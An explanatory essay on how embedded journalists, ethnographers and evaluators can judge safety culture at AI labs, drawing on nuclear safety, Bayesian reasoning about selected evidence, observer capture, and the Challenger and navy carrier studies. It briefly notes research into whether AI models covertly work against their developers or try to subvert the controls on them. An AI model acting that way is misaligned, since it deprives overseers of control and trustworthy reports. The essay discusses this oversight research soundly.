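# What embedded journalism and ethnography can reveal about safety culture in AI labs

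## Safety culture and the outsiders admitted to observe it

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger when safety conflicts with its other goals. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, sometimes let outsiders in to see how they work, but the labs set the terms, which can be narrow. *What Is Claude?*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's profile of the AI company Anthropic for *The New Yorker*, describes a first visit to its San Francisco headquarters in May 2025. Outsiders could enter only two of the ten floors, and guards in black intercepted anyone who stepped over the wrong threshold. Even in the tenth-floor café, outside the secure area, somebody escorted the reporter to the bathroom.

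Lewis-Kraus thought the security was probably justified, since people sometimes loiter outside the building with telephoto lenses, but it limited the reporting. People told Lewis-Kraus that almost every desk on the closed floors held a tungsten cube, a souvenir of an experiment in which Anthropic's AI model Claude ran an office vending machine. A visitor kept off those floors has to take even minor details like this on trust, along with what the people working there do when a test goes badly.

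### Why outsiders want to look inside

Many of a lab's decisions about testing, delay and release leave no public trace. Suppose a tester finds something worrying a week before a launch. Managers may postpone the launch, order more tests or go ahead on schedule. If the company never announced a date, customers cannot tell a postponement from an ordinary wait, and a company that overrules its tester has little reason to disclose it.

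Companies also use models internally before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, argued that developers racing toward artificial general intelligence have reasons to hold more of their systems back from the public. A system used internally may also have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests of a finished model come too late to catch trouble that arose earlier in development. Apollo added that a company's rules, safeguards and habits for handling a model can matter as much to the danger as the model itself. Its examples were whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds when a model behaves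 alarmingly, which is largely a matter of safety culture.

Apollo had an interest in this argument, because it does such work and has since agreed to do it inside OpenAI. But Anthropic, which takes on the burden and exposure of letting evaluators in, accepted much the same premise. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Written questions from outside are a weak substitute for seeing the work. Leicht complained in *send them in* that lawmakers who write to AI companies get answers that the companies' own employees soon disavow.

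### A definition from nuclear power

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the Chernobyl accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced it in 1986 and expanded on it in 1988, but left its meaning open and gave little guidance on how to assess it. The group tried to address both problems in *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, which defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant take priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

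INSAG said that safety must override production and project schedules if necessary. The definition given earlier stresses conflict for the same reason. An organization shows its priorities when safety requires it to give something up, and an observer learns little from a week in which nothing was at stake. INSAG's wording also differs from that more neutral definition because it describes the culture a plant ought to have, so a careless plant would have no safety culture at all. For comparing companies, it is more useful to assume that each has some habits and priorities for dealing with danger, and to ask what they are and how well they hold up. The IAEA later widened INSAG's definition. The version that nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* reproduces adds behaviour to attitudes and refers to protection and safety in general instead of nuclear plants alone.

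INSAG recognized that a questioning attitude or a sense of personal responsibility is intangible, and it predicted that every organization would read its description and insist, "But this is what we do already". So it looked for tangible signs from which one could infer these attitudes. The signs included whether staff follow a procedure strictly even when a quicker method is available, whether managers base rewards on output alone, and whether people report errors that had no apparent consequences. Another was what managers tell staff who worry about the delay when a safety concern holds up a reactor's restart. Counterparts at an AI lab could include a bonus tied to a launch date, or a near miss in testing that nobody wrote up.

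INSAG held that good procedures were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It wanted people to be alert, use sound judgement and understand why each step matters. These qualities are harder to observe than procedures. A visitor can confirm in an afternoon that a review meeting takes place, but may need to attend many to learn whether anyone there would ever say no.

The nuclear model fits AI labs imperfectly. INSAG wrote its questions mainly for self-examination by people who already had full access to the plant. It also assumed that inspectors had the backing of the state. Legislation stands at the top of its scheme, and it expected regulators to have enough staff, money and power to act. Leicht, by contrast, described outside access to AI developers as purely voluntary. A frontier lab also does the research, designs the product and operates it. INSAG treated these as the work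 of different organizations with somewhat different duties, and expected researchers, for instance, to stay alert to the misuse of their work. A lab that does all three could therefore be careful in one role and careless in another.

### Artefacts, stated values and assumptions

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), Edgar Schein, a scholar of organizations at MIT, explained more generally why culture is hard to see from outside. He distinguished three levels of a culture by how visible they are to an observer.

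Artefacts are whatever a newcomer can see, hear and feel: the building, the way people dress and talk, the organization chart, the routines. Schein called this level easy to observe and very difficult to decipher. Egyptians and Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs, while the Mayans used them as temples as well as tombs. Anthropic's closed floors are also an artefact. They are equally consistent with a company that guards its models against theft, which is itself a safety measure, and with one that dislikes scrutiny. Schein warned that observers who try to infer deeper beliefs from artefacts alone will project their own reactions onto them. For example, a reporter used to an open newsroom may find locked doors sinister, while a former intelligence officer would hardly notice them.

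Stated values are the beliefs and rules that members use to describe their group to themselves and others. They may match what people do, or they may be aspirations or rationalizations. Schein's example was Hewlett-Packard, which celebrated consensus and teamwork while engineers in its computer division had to be competitive and political to get ahead. An example from an AI lab is the pledge that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed in November but judged that they fell short of the pledge. The agreements cover only a first phase, and OpenAI may yet close the gap. Until it does, the pledge is evidence of what the company wants to be known for. INSAG gave such declarations more weight than Schein's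 account would allow, calling a company's safety policy statement the primary indication of commitment at the top.

The deepest level consists of unspoken assumptions. When a solution works repeatedly, people stop thinking of it as a choice and eventually find any alternative inconceivable. No published study supplies a ready example for AI labs, but a hypothetical case shows how this could happen. If a lab has released a dozen models and repaired each one's faults after release, its staff may come to assume that they can always repair a fault later. Nobody would write this assumption into a policy, and the staff would honestly say that they take safety seriously. An observer would notice the assumption only when someone proposed waiting and everyone else in the room found the proposal odd.

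An outsider trying to understand a group's culture can follow Schein's advice, quoted on nuclearsafety.info, to look for places where practice conflicts with stated values and then work out what is driving the practice. Schein thought that the meaning of artefacts gradually becomes clear to an observer who lives in the group long enough. Someone in a hurry has to ask insiders, who mostly supply stated values. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, Schein wrote that an observer can often use visible evidence to describe how a group behaves without understanding why.

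Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety at one moment, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Schein classed climate as an artefact, a product of the underlying culture. Climate doesn't always reflect that culture accurately. Employees at a young lab that has never had to choose between a launch and a safety concern may sincerely report that their managers put safety first, because nothing has tested that belief. After a bitter argument over a release, the same employees may give low scores even though the lab delayed the release, which is fairly good evidence that it takes safety seriously.

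### Journalists, ethnographers and embedded evaluators

Embedding means placing an outsider inside an organization, with its agreement, for days, months or years. The outsider may be a journalist, an ethnographer or an embedded evaluator. An ethnographer is a researcher who watches people at work closely and for a long time, keeps field notes, and supports them with interviews and documents. An embedded evaluator is an independent technical assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Leaders of frontier labs promised evaluators this access in September 2026, as Apollo recounted in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table gives the usual position of each type of outsider, though particular agreements vary.

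| | Journalist | Ethnographer | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length of stay | Hours or days, sometimes with return visits over months | Months to years | Weeks to months |
| What each may see | The rooms, staff and demonstrations that the company offers | Daily work, meetings and some documents in the teams that agree to take part | Models, code, training and monitoring records, and technical staff, within an agreed scope |
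| Who can veto publication | Normally only the editor, though the company may set rules on quotation beforehand | Usually nobody outright, though the host may insist on anonymity or check for confidential material | Depends on the contract; a company without a veto may still require redactions |
| Whom each answers to | Editors and readers | A university, its ethics board and other scholars | The evaluator's own organization, which has contractual duties to the lab |

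The evaluator's column varies most. Leicht complained that investigators got six days to look into an incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, kept staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced a four-month stay at OpenAI.

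Evaluators can also see far more than a reporter can. Lewis-Kraus had an escort, while six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the evaluators' questions are technical. METR spent eleven weeks measuring how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Apollo's pilot concerns whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Such teams learn about a lab's habits and priorities only as a by-product. An ethnographer would focus on those habits, but may be unable to tell whether a given training run is dangerous.

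For outside observers, the right to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes noted that the company can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. Under terms that Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may do little to limit findings about a model, but it restricts findings about culture much more, because conversations are often the main evidence for them and independent proof is rare.

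Observers also disagree about whom an embedded evaluator answers to. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection has force, because an evaluator that loses its access can study only what the public can, while a magazine can keep reporting from other sources. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, called for safeguards that would reduce this dependence, including full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

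All these outsiders work under negotiated access, meaning that they and the host agree on terms covering places, people, documents, duration and publication. These terms let the host choose what an observer sees, a practice called selective exposure. (In media research, the phrase instead refers to people's preference for news that agrees with them.) Selective exposure can occur without dishonesty, as when a press officer offers a reporter the lab's most thoughtful safety researcher.

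Capture occurs when an observer's judgement drifts toward the interests or outlook of the observed. Access journalism, which depends on the continued cooperation of the people it covers, is vulnerable to capture, as are evaluators who hope to be invited back. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with companies influenced some of its decisions, including how readily it contested redactions. METR stood by its conclusions, and its admission of pressure is far from proof of capture.

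The observer effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching. A long stay may weaken this effect as staff get used to the observer and resume their usual habits, but it also gives the observer time to befriend them, which could bias the account.

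## How much a guided visit can prove

Suppose a reporter touring a lab hears that managers postponed a launch because a tester objected. Even if the story is true, how much it reveals about the lab's safety culture depends on how easily a careless lab could have told a similar one and on who chose it. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for updating beliefs based on evidence, can account for both.

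### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. So a visitor who sees something reassuring, such as a well-attended safety meeting, should ask how often careless labs hold such meetings too.

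The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a lab's safety culture is either strong or weak, and an observer starts with even odds. In a strong lab 40% of safety objections delay a launch, and in a weak lab 10% do. The observer picks one past objection at random and finds that it delayed a launch. This result is four times as likely in a strong lab (a likelihood ratio of 4), so the odds that the culture is strong rise to 4 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

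Now suppose the lab's press office has 20 objections to choose from and presents the one that makes the company look best. The observer will hear about a delay as long as there was at least one. If each objection independently has a probability p of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − (1 − p)^20, which is nearly 100% for a strong lab and 88% for a weak one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, and the probability that the culture is strong reaches only 53%. The observer has learned very little, even if they read the same documents and interviewed the same people as before.

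Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* makes the same point with a biased coin. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. The listener therefore has to consider how the speaker chose what to report, as well as the reported facts.

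A judge can sometimes learn more from the best results of a larger batch than from the same number of random ones. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show that this depends on how the results are distributed, and that selection helps the judge when results vary around the true quality in a bell curve. For example, the best of 20 exam answers varies less from one sitting to the next than a single random answer does, so it can be a steadier guide to a candidate's ability, provided the judge knows it was the best of 20. The delayed-launch example loses so much information because it records only whether a delay occurred, and nearly every lab can find one. An observer who could grade how difficult and expensive each delay was would learn more from the host's best case.

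People may not make these corrections well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which one player could select favourable results to win another's approval. The players selecting results behaved much as theory predicted, but those evaluating the results departed significantly from the predictions.

### Why damaging findings usually weigh more

A host tries to show flattering episodes and hide damaging ones. When an observer finds a damaging episode anyway, for instance in a document nobody thought to remove, the host's preferences cannot explain why it turned up. The table extends the example to several ways of learning about an objection. "Overruled" means the launch went ahead on time.

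| What the observer learns | Chance in a strong lab | Chance in a weak lab | Likelihood ratio for a strong culture | Probability of a strong culture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random objection caused a delay | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| The host's best case of 20 was a delay | nearly 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |
| A random objection was overruled | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |
| The host has no delay among 20 to show | 0.004% | 12% | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

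An overruled objection is fairly weak evidence, because even the strong lab overrules most objections. But one that the observer finds by chance lowers the probability that the lab is strong by ten percentage points, while the host's best case raises it by only three. The probability falls much further if the host has nothing good to show. Commenters on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* at the forum LessWrong noted that when a skilled advocate presents a weak case, the listener can infer that no better one was available. In practice this inference is less secure than the table suggests, since a lab may have good episodes that it cannot discuss for legal or security reasons.

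One objection to giving damaging findings more weight is that reporters select too. Editors are more likely to want a story about a tester whom managers overruled than one about a tester they listened to. A reporter who searches 20 objections for the worst will almost certainly find one that was overruled at either kind of lab, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1. Damaging evidence that someone searched for therefore deserves the same discount as flattering evidence that a press officer searched for.

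The discount is smaller for rare and serious events. Suppose managers punish the person who objected in 1% of cases at a strong lab and 10% at a weak one. A randomly chosen case is then ten times as likely to show punishment at the weak lab. If a reporter searches 20 cases for one example, the chance of finding it is 18% at the strong lab and 88% at the weak one, so the finding still favours a weak culture by almost 5 to 1. Reporters' taste for drama is therefore a much weaker reason to discount a story about retaliation than one about ordinary friction. *Read the Sequences* also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. Otherwise, a company's defenders could dismiss all critical reporting, and its critics could dismiss all favourable reporting.

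The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that letting outsiders in can make a lab look less safe than a closed one, because they see more of its faults. Suppose an open lab has four serious faults in a year and outsiders learn of two, while a closed lab has 20 and outsiders learn of one. The public may conclude that the closed lab is safer. If the press and regulators do too, they give every lab a reason to keep observers out.

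Damaging findings can therefore count against a lab without showing that it is worse than a rival nobody has examined. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in embedded evaluators, who may well find problems that would have stayed hidden at a company without any. A fair comparison needs similar access at each lab, or at least some estimate of how likely observers were to notice a fault if it existed. If that chance was tiny, a clean record is almost no evidence that the lab is free of faults. A lab that volunteers an embarrassing failure has also shown some candour, which should partly offset the failure.

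### Costly signals and cheap talk

Some favourable evidence is still informative when the host selects it, because a weak lab has little of it to select from. Suppose a strong lab cancels a lucrative product in response to 10% of safety objections and a weak lab in response to 0.5%. If a visitor learns about one objection chosen at random and it led to a cancellation, the likelihood ratio in favour of a strong lab is 20. If the host instead picks the best of 20 objections, the ratio is still about 9, because most weak labs have no cancellation to present.

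Economists explain such cases with the theory of signalling. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, in money and effort, and makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity. The same is true for any threshold between 1 and 2.

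Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for those who have the quality in question. A large safety conference may cost millions, but that spending doesn't show that a lab is careful, because a rich and careless lab can pay for it as easily as a rich and careful one. Letting an outsider open randomly chosen incident files comes much closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a lab with a strong safety culture would lose some staff time, while a lab with a weak one could lose its reputation. A costly signal of safety culture is therefore an act that an organization with a weak safety culture would lose too much by imitating.

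Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make just as easily whether or not it is true. A lab's declaration that safety comes first has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since every lab has a reason to make it. Unlike the job applicants in Spence's model, who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, a frontier lab makes promises to much the same audience year after year. If outsiders can check whether it kept them, a good record makes its next promise somewhat more credible.

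Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. They described four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
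- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of a system.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A public commitment does little to distinguish strong labs from weak ones if outsiders can't tell when a company breaks it. Reducible costs, which a company can recoup over time, may also be poor evidence of its priorities, because a company indifferent to safety might make the same investment for the commercial return.

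Labs can also fake signals of safety. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard a signal is to send without performing the action behind it. A company that postpones a launch because it is short of computing power can describe the delay as a safety measure, and a visitor would struggle to tell the difference. The paper also raises the question of how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning. Once observers start to reward delays, labs have a reason to announce early launch dates and then postpone them.

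### Four routes to capture

The host filters what observers see, and capture then filters what they report. If an observer would be as likely to write a favorable report about a weak lab as about a strong one, that report has a likelihood ratio near 1, however good the access was. Observers can drift toward a host's outlook because of money, friendship, shared beliefs, or the need for future access, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

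An observer who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They proposed standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Agreeing on the length of the stay and the right to publish before work begins would also help keep the company from restricting either after an unwelcome finding. A magazine can also send a different writer next time, so that the first writer does not depend on being let back in.

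Money is the most familiar route, including fees, grants and the prospect of a job at the lab. Brundage and colleagues called for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure is the easiest of these to arrange and probably the weakest, because it reveals the incentive without removing it. A common fund that companies pay into but do not control would go further, as long as they could not withdraw after a bad report.

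Observers can grow friendly toward their hosts even on a short visit and without being paid. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, cites the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who met officials at the US Treasury in 2009 along with other bloggers. Waldman left with more sympathy for the officials and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little," though the only material benefit was cookies. Kwak doubted that anyone could or should remove the human element from such dealings, since close relationships also help information flow. An organization can still rotate its observers, though it then loses what they have learned about the place. It can also have a colleague who has never met the hosts check the draft against the field notes.

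Shared beliefs are the hardest to guard against, because the observer feels no pressure. Kwak argued that before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators tended to adopt the views of people they saw as members of their own group or as having higher status. In one anecdote, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, where an executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the employee told the executive. Kwak expected this influence to be strongest where an industry has high status and a notable social purpose, the issues are technically complex, and the two sides resemble each other and have many social ties. Much of this seems to apply to AI labs and the specialists who evaluate them.

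The theory is difficult to test, as Kwak conceded, because people who have absorbed an industry's outlook can usually give respectable reasons for it. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried by surveying supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities. One question was whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who identified more with the sector reported performing their duties less well, unless they also had a strong professional identity as supervisors. This evidence is suggestive at best, because respondents rated their own performance by imagining what their boss would say, and poor performance does not necessarily mean leniency.

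Still, the Dutch result suggests that it would help to give evaluators their own profession, with colleagues who would lose respect for them if they went easy on a host. Kwak suggested recruiting from varied backgrounds and appointing devil's advocates. A team visiting an AI lab might include someone who doubts that the company should be building frontier models at all. That person would also have biases, but they would differ from the host's.

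### What an observer can do about selection

The most direct remedy is for the observer to choose the episodes. A visitor could ask for the complete list of safety objections from the past year and pick five at random, or set a rule in advance, such as studying the last three launches. If the files are sensitive, the lab could list them by date and short title and open only the ones the visitor picks. A refusal is weak evidence against the lab, because a careful company also has secrets to protect.

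Even an observer who chooses at random may draw from the wrong list. On 20 April 2010, two managers from BP and two from the rig's owner, Transocean, were touring the Deepwater Horizon when the well beneath it blew out. A major purpose of their visit was to emphasize safety. According to testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010), they had come to commend the crew for seven years without an accident that cost anyone a day's work. Hopkins found in *Management walks arounds* (2011) that the visitors paid almost no attention to the safety-critical work under way, although there were several signs that the well was out of control. All four knew drilling well, and Hopkins thought they would almost certainly have recognized those signs if they had looked. He argued that visiting managers tend to think of safety as a matter of slips, trips and falls.

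The crew's record was accurate, but it measured a different danger. An observer at an AI lab could make the same mistake by studying how politely a chatbot refuses bad requests during a week when the serious question is what permissions to give a new model inside the company. Before choosing episodes to study, the observer should find out which current decisions could do the most harm and ask to follow those.

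It also helps to ask how many safety concerns employees raised in total. Without that number, "We delayed a launch over a safety concern" means little. In the example above, learning that the host's best case was a delay raised the probability of a strong culture to 53%. Learning that eight of the 20 objections caused delays would raise it above 99%, and learning that only two did would lower it to about 1%. Real cases would be less clear-cut, because objections are not independent of one another and the company decides which complaints to record as objections. An observer can test the count by asking several employees what they raised and checking whether it appears in the log. Critics' claims should be put in proportion too. Similar complaints from five former employees mean more if the five come from a team of eight than from a company of thousands.

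Finally, an observer should talk to people the host did not propose. The most useful are often those who were present at an episode the company has already described, such as the tester who objected, the manager who wanted to launch, and anyone who has since left. Choosing them by their role helps the observer avoid relying on either the press officer's favourites or the people most eager to complain. The observer should contact them away from the office and not tell the company who agreed to talk, because employees are likely to be guarded when they know the manager who arranged the interview will read their quotes.

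## Ethnographies of nuclear, space and naval organizations

Four studies of dangerous work show how much a researcher's findings depend on their access. Diane Vaughan explained a space shuttle disaster using documents that a presidential commission had obtained from NASA. A team from Berkeley went to sea as guests of the US Navy. Scott Sagan reconstructed near misses with nuclear weapons from official records, and Hugh Gusterson studied bomb designers largely from outside the classified parts of their laboratory.

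### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at the contractor that made the boosters had objected that the rubber-like rings might not work in the forecast cold, but NASA managers went ahead. The presidential commission investigating the accident learned that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. Its report suggested that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly taken a chance and broken NASA's own rules.

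In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled choosing the Challenger case because it looked like a clear example of misconduct. Her access was unusually good for someone who had never worked at NASA. The commission investigating the accident could demand every document about the boosters, and it later deposited its evidence in the National Archives. There Vaughan could consult more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. She also interviewed participants herself, but left the five key managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask questions that the commission hadn't. The commission had three months for its work, while Vaughan's book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, appeared ten years after the accident.

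In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan examined the three most controversial rule violations and found that the managers had followed the rules. In one case, after severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. Commission members mistook the waivers for evidence that the manager had ignored the constraint.

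Vaughan concluded that the cause was what she called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. With the O-rings, it worked roughly like this:

1. After a flight, engineers found damage to the O-rings that they had not expected.
2. They treated the damage as a sign of potential danger and analysed it.
3. Sometimes they also tried a repair. One, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, was to add heat-resistant putty as a second sealant.
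4. Engineers and managers agreed that the remaining risk was acceptable, and set a numerical standard for it.
5. The next shuttle came home safely, so the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage.

As the cycle repeated, they accepted more and more erosion. The warnings were also hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, a repair and several undamaged flights might suggest that the problem was over. Later, damage became so common that it no longer seemed to mean much. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the risk assessments that justified earlier flights. Most of the people involved treated the unusually cold forecast for the launch as one more anomaly to assess.

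A visitor to NASA in 1985 would probably have left reassured. A photograph from that year shows two technicians in surgical scrubs inspecting an O-ring and placing it in its groove. Engineers had to defend their risk assessments in four levels of adversarial review, which anyone could attend. NASA postponed launches so often that the press mocked it, and the same engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay. A delay that long was a real sacrifice, so it was good evidence that NASA would stop for a danger it recognized. It was much weaker evidence about the O-rings, because by then the staff no longer saw damage to them as a reason to stop.

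Asking the staff might not have helped either. Vaughan found that before the final teleconference, even Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who fought hardest against the launch, had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". The risk assessments for every part of the shuttle used the words "acceptable risk", which might have alarmed an outsider. More than 700 parts were also in the same category as the boosters for how serious a failure would be, so a visitor would have had little reason to single out the O-rings.

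Much of what a visitor learned would also have depended on which meeting they attended. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts. An important guest would probably have been taken to the top-level review, where the charts had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes.

The visitor's best chance would have been to pick one recurring problem and ask how much damage engineers had originally expected, how much they accepted now and how often they had waived the constraint. NASA's outside safety regulators were poorly placed to do this because they visited infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them what was serious. Nuclear regulators station inspectors at plants permanently, but the inspectors can still miss a slow deterioration, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

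According to Astronomy magazine, the leading explanation of the disaster before Vaughan's book was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to put harmony ahead of criticism. An observer at a single meeting may notice people suppressing their doubts in this way. But if the group shares a mistaken standard developed over several years, its members can argue openly and still reach the wrong answer.

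When Boisjoly read the draft of Vaughan's account, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint has some merit, because conformity does not easily explain why engineers argued against the launch that night. Vaughan's evidence strongly counters the charge that managers had broken the rules for years, but it gives less support to their decision to overrule the people who knew the O-rings best.

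Another problem is that Vaughan studied a case she knew had ended in disaster. Organizations routinely accept small departures from what they expected, mostly without harm. NASA did not normalize every anomaly, either. Investigators of the later Columbia accident found that the agency had halted launches to repair other technical problems from the same period. An observer can therefore use Vaughan's theory to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely an accepted anomaly is to cause an accident.

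The Columbia accident gave the theory some support. The shuttle broke up in February 2003 after a piece of foam insulation hit its wing during launch. Vaughan (2006) recounted in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classed the problem as an acceptable risk. "We were comfortable with it," the programme's manager said after the accident. Vaughan had predicted another disaster in the last paragraph of her book, and the accident board adopted much of her explanation. The board was not an independent test of the theory, however, because its chairman read the book two weeks after the accident and Vaughan went on to write a chapter of the board's report.

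### Guests aboard the aircraft carriers

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied why some organizations that seemed bound to have serious accidents had so few. They called these high reliability organizations. Their best-known fieldwork was on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. According to *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011), team members went aboard for five to ten days at a time over three years. They spread out to reduce individual bias, so one might work on deck while another observed the bridge. La Porte had been an attack pilot in the Marine Corps, which probably helped the team understand what it saw.

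Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, wrote that they had expected a constant series of formal orders and salutes. They often found this, but during flight operations the steep hierarchy flattened. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. The navy did not punish sailors who stopped flights unnecessarily, and officers often publicly congratulated those who turned out to be right.

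The team also found that the crew checked one another constantly. When a plane lands on a carrier, it catches a cable, and the crew must set the machinery attached to the cable for that plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the settings were called out. The Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing while the researchers were aboard, which meant about a million settings, with no recorded error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. This record is evidence of reliability, because if such errors had happened once in every 100,000 settings, the ship should have lost about ten planes.

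Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so. Surprisingly, the researchers, who described the ship as "one gigantic school", thought this turnover made it safer in some ways, because the constant arrival of new people forced everyone to keep teaching, learning and questioning old habits.

The main objection is to how the team chose its cases. Bourrier writes that the researchers decided in advance which organizations were highly reliable and never meant to test a larger sample. Roberts later acknowledged in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that researchers in the field still mostly select organizations for the outcome they are trying to explain. Without comparable studies of ships with bad records, nobody can tell how much more common practices such as a sailor's right to halt flights are on ships with good records. Roberts also noted that flight operations are only part of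 what a carrier does, so the team's findings on deck may not hold for weapons handling or navigation.

The navy's role as host is a subtler concern. The article appeared in the navy's own academic journal and thanked its "gracious host", but it included criticism. The researchers reported that the navy had cut one ship's training before deployment by two weeks to save money, which visibly increased the risks to its crew and equipment. They also criticized a "can-do" attitude that made officers reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready. The navy could use the finding about training, however, because it supported spending more on time at sea. Even accurate researchers can find it easier to publish criticisms that their hosts want others to hear.

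It is also unclear how long such a finding stays true. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, discussed the US submarine Greeneville, which struck a Japanese fishing boat. Two crew members had not questioned their commander, although their jobs required it. The newsletter described the vessel as going from a high to a low reliability organization "in a matter of hours", so an observer who had left the day before would have written a favourable report.

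### Sagan's nuclear near misses

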